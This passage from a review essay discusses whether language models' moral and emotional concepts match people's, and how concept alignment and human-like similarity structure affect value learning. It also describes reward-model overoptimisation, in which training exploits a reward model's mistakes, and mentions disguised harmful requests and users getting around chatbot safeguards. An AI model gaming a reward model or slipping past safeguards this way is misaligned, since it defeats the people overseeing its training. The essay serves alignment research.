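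A larger study, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), reached a less favourable conclusion. It started from prototype theory, which says that people organise a concept around central examples and judge new cases by how typical they are. Across 23 models, the internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve degrees of typicality within a category. The problem persisted across model sizes and stages of training.

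These findings can both be true, because one direction in a model's activations may carry information about care even if the activations mostly vary for other reasons, such as topic or style. Measuring activations along that direction will reveal the information, but comparing overall distances between them may not.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the representations, by training models on 251,334 moral annotations in two ways. Standard training on responses taught the models the intended judgements, but left their moral categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to attacks that disguise a harmful request. Training that rearranged the representations to fit people's categorisation improved explicit judgements less, but consistently made the models more resistant to these attacks. Both methods used the same data, so the difference in resistance is the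 best evidence so far that human-like structure matters in this area.

### Emotions with sharper edges

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of people's and models' similarity structure in a value-relevant domain, in this case emotions. Seventy-two people and eight language models were asked to imagine the same 270 everyday situations, each with a named emotion such as guilt, and to rate each situation from 1 to 11 on 17 questions, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The ratings place each situation at a point in a 17-dimensional space, so each emotion forms a cloud of points.

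The overall layout was similar for people and models, but every model placed situations involving the same emotion closer together than people did, and different emotions further apart. A simple classifier used to identify the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 out of 1 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Different models also agreed with one another more closely than groups of people did.

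Random variation in people's answers could blur their clouds, since each situation received fewer than four ratings per question on average. The researchers checked for this. They also showed that individual differences were fairly stable, since a participant's tendencies on half the situations predicted those on the other half (r = 0.66). Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities made almost no difference. Giving them personalities made their answers more varied, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved the ratings further from people's.

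A model could represent guilt as unpleasant and involving responsibility, but treat nearly all guilt alike. It would do well on typical cases but poorly when someone's guilt is unusual.

### Can people predict a model's moral judgements?

No published study appears to have asked people to predict a model's moral judgements. *A moral Turing test* (2026) comes closest, but it tested a different skill, recognising a model's writing. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

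A prediction task would reveal little on ordinary cases, because models' average ratings track people's so closely that participants could succeed by projecting their own opinions onto the model. Reworded scenarios would be more informative. Someone who projects would expect a model to rate the person who closed the lift door on a mosquito leniently, and would be wrong about GPT-4o-mini.

### Must concepts align before values?

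In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that agreement on values is not enough if people and AI systems understand the situation differently. For example, a young child who sees the same amount of juice in a tall glass and a wide one will usually think the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair. Using the same words does not guarantee shared concepts either. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, a part of it, or a stage in its life, and the pointing fits all three.

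*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument precise using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The machine usually assumes that the person fully understands the situation. If a pedestrian who has never heard of bike lanes stands in one, the machine may conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

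The remedy is to infer the person's goals and their understanding together. If R is what the person wants, T̃ is how they think the world works, and ζ is the path they took, then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building, and she may not know it is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. To use invented numbers, say people who know all the routes go to their preferred place 95% of the time, and both preferences are equally likely at first. A machine that assumes Alice knows the building is unlocked will give only a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery. If it instead allows a 50% chance that she does not know, in which case she would go to the restaurant 95% of the time whatever she prefers, that chance becomes 0.50/(0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%. The machine can learn more from a trip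 on which the bakery is easy to reach.

The paper also gives a limit on how much worse a machine can do if it ignores the person's understanding:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, R_max is the largest reward, and D is the largest mismatch between what actions do and what the person thinks they do. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could lead to a large loss of reward in tasks where the distant future matters.

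In a simulation, characters crossed grids with shortcuts that some of them did not recognise. When a character who did not recognise the shortcuts could reach its preferred goal on only one grid out of three, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% inferred the right preference, and at least 98% did in each of the other three cases.

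This shows that misunderstanding someone's view of a situation can lead to a wrong inference about their values. It does not show that alignment must happen in two stages, because the successful method inferred both at once. The grid also tests a simpler concept than fairness. The machine started with the concept of a shortcut and only had to infer whether the character had it too. With fairness, the machine may lack the human concept, in which case it could not recover it by reasoning over the possibilities it already has. Sharing a concept is also not enough for alignment, since people who agree about what counts as cruelty to animals can disagree about how much it matters.

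### Learning values from human-like similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like representations help a machine learn values from feedback. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. They had 200 people rate the actions on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty, and another 200 judge how similar the actions were.

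The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities between actions. It estimated the value of an action from the ratings of similar ones. With two rated actions, and some simplifying assumptions, the estimate for a new action is

ŷ = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two ratings relative to neutral, g is the new action's similarity to each of them, and c is their similarity to each other. Suppose that two kinds of theft have ratings of −40 and −30 and a similarity of 0.6, and that the new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the learner's table gives it a similarity of 0.8 to the thefts, as people might, the estimate is 0.8 × (−70)/1.6 = −35. If the table gives it only 0.2, the estimate is about −9, and the learner will treat not paying as nearly harmless.

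In the main experiment, the tables came from 20 language models, including small ones that only convert sentences into lists of numbers. Each learner made 1,000 choices, each time choosing from ten of 25 actions and receiving feedback based on people's ratings. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Wynn and colleagues measured how closely each table matched people's similarity judgements and correlated this with the learner's average reward.

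They also compared a learner that used people's similarity judgements with one whose table reflected only the length of each description. The last two columns below show how many of 1,000 choices among the unseen actions had a human rating below 50 out of 100.

| Quality | Correlation with reward while learning | Correlation with reward on unseen actions | Low-rated choices, human similarities | Low-rated choices, text length |
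|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 75 | 547 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 266 | 641 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 410 | 562 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 144 | 574 |

As the theory predicts, more human-like similarities helped the learner most with unseen actions, because it had no other information about them. They did not help it judge which unseen actions were difficult, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the individual.

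The effect on safety during learning is less clear. For morality, compassion, loyalty and integrity, learners with more human-like tables made slightly more low-rated choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these choices were rated just below 50, and that the same learners avoided the worst actions more often.

Other details limit what the experiment shows about AI systems. The most human-like table, from GPT-4, had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's judgements, and 20 models is a small sample for estimating a trend. Text length is also a weak baseline. Even the learner that used people's own similarity judgements made 410 low-rated choices for compassion, possibly because few of the actions were compassionate.

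When nine chat models did a version of the morality task in text, they hardly ever chose immoral actions, presumably because they had already learned in training how people judge such simple actions. That left little for human-like similarities to improve, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its reward was only 0.1. The experiment supports the modest claim that a learner that groups actions as people do needs less feedback to extend people's ratings to new actions.

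### Optimising against a model of preferences

A perturbation test searches for a picture that raises a network's score for "cat" and then asks whether people see a cat. There is a close counterpart for values. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers from a language model, then train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

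P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 2 points, for instance, means an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model corresponds to the attacked classifier, and the penalty to a perturbation budget. The training searches for whatever raises the reward model's score, including answers it scores too highly by mistake, even though nobody intends to fool it.

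A reward model's rare mistakes become common when a system searches many answers for the highest score. Suppose a reward model judges 999 of every 1,000 answers sensibly and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. A test on randomly chosen answers would show it to be 99.9% reliable. But a system that generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a misjudged answer about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers it will do so 63% of the time, and with 5,000 more than 99% of the time.

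Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Since asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, a large reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised answers against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the system simply kept the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the curve

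R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and declines after that. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

Researchers can therefore forecast roughly when optimisation will start to do harm, at least in that setting. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary people can look at an answer and tell that a reward model will overrate it. Some cases should be easy. If raters tend to favour long, confident answers, anyone who knows this can expect padding and overconfidence, just as people learned how a question-answering network tended to respond. Other overrated answers may look like random noise, with no cue that a person could recognise.

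Li and colleagues say that people can easily recognise the harmful intent in the disguised requests in their study. Someone who projects their own understanding onto the model could therefore wrongly expect it to recognise that intent too.

### Are adversarial examples a small version of the alignment problem?

Fort expects networks' value-relevant concepts to differ from human ones in hidden ways, as their visual concepts do. People cannot write down the rule by which they recognise a tortoise, so engineers convey it through examples. The resulting network agrees with people on nearly all ordinary pictures and even on very noisy ones. Yet near almost any picture there is another that looks unchanged to people and that the network gets badly wrong. Such pictures are so rare that random testing will not find them, but there are so many of them that a deliberate search nearly always does. Fort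 extends this argument to values because engineers convey them in the same way, through examples and ratings.

On this view, adversarial training also gives reason for concern, because there are too many possible errors to correct one by one. Fort compares it to the safeguards on chatbots, which users repeatedly get around. Vision is an easier problem than values, because everyone agrees what a tortoise looks like and researchers have standard tests. If researchers cannot make a network robust in vision, they have little reason to be confident about values.

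The best opposing argument is that a system that can reason about its first judgement might catch many errors that a classifier cannot. A classifier makes a single quick judgement and cannot look again, ask a question or notice that its answer makes no sense. People handle unfamiliar situations by thinking, experimenting and talking to each other, as well as by perception.

Larger networks trained on more data have also become more like people, for instance in relying more on shape than on texture. If the odd errors came from small datasets and limited training, they should keep getting rarer. Many perturbations also stop working if the picture is rotated slightly, so they may reveal little about what a system will do when nobody is attacking it.

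The evidence for improvement with scale mostly concerns typical inputs, while Fort's argument concerns the worst inputs that a search can find. A network can improve greatly on typical inputs and still fail on the worst ones. Optimisation against a reward model also weakens the reply that real systems face no attacker, because the training process searches for such inputs.

The evidence on values gives limited support to optimism about scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. But the weak moral categories that Li and colleagues found persisted in larger models. *Too Categorical to be Human* also found that the most capable models had the most uniform emotion concepts, which made them less like people in this respect than older models were.

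People's judgement is a less secure standard than the analogy assumes. Fort doubts that any small change to an image could make a person see a cat as a rocket, but perturbations from robust networks changed most of people's answers in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. Those perturbations were larger than the ones that fool standard networks. The weakness matters more for values, because a system that optimises for people's approval could succeed by changing what they approve of, and there is no equivalent of the unaltered photograph to check their answers against.

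Researchers could narrow this disagreement by training reward models of increasing size on the same human preferences, searching equally hard for answers that each model scores highly, and having new participants judge the top-scoring answers without seeing the scores. If scale solves the problem, the share of these answers that people reject should fall towards zero as the models grow. If Fort is right, a harder search should keep finding answers that people reject, even with the largest model.
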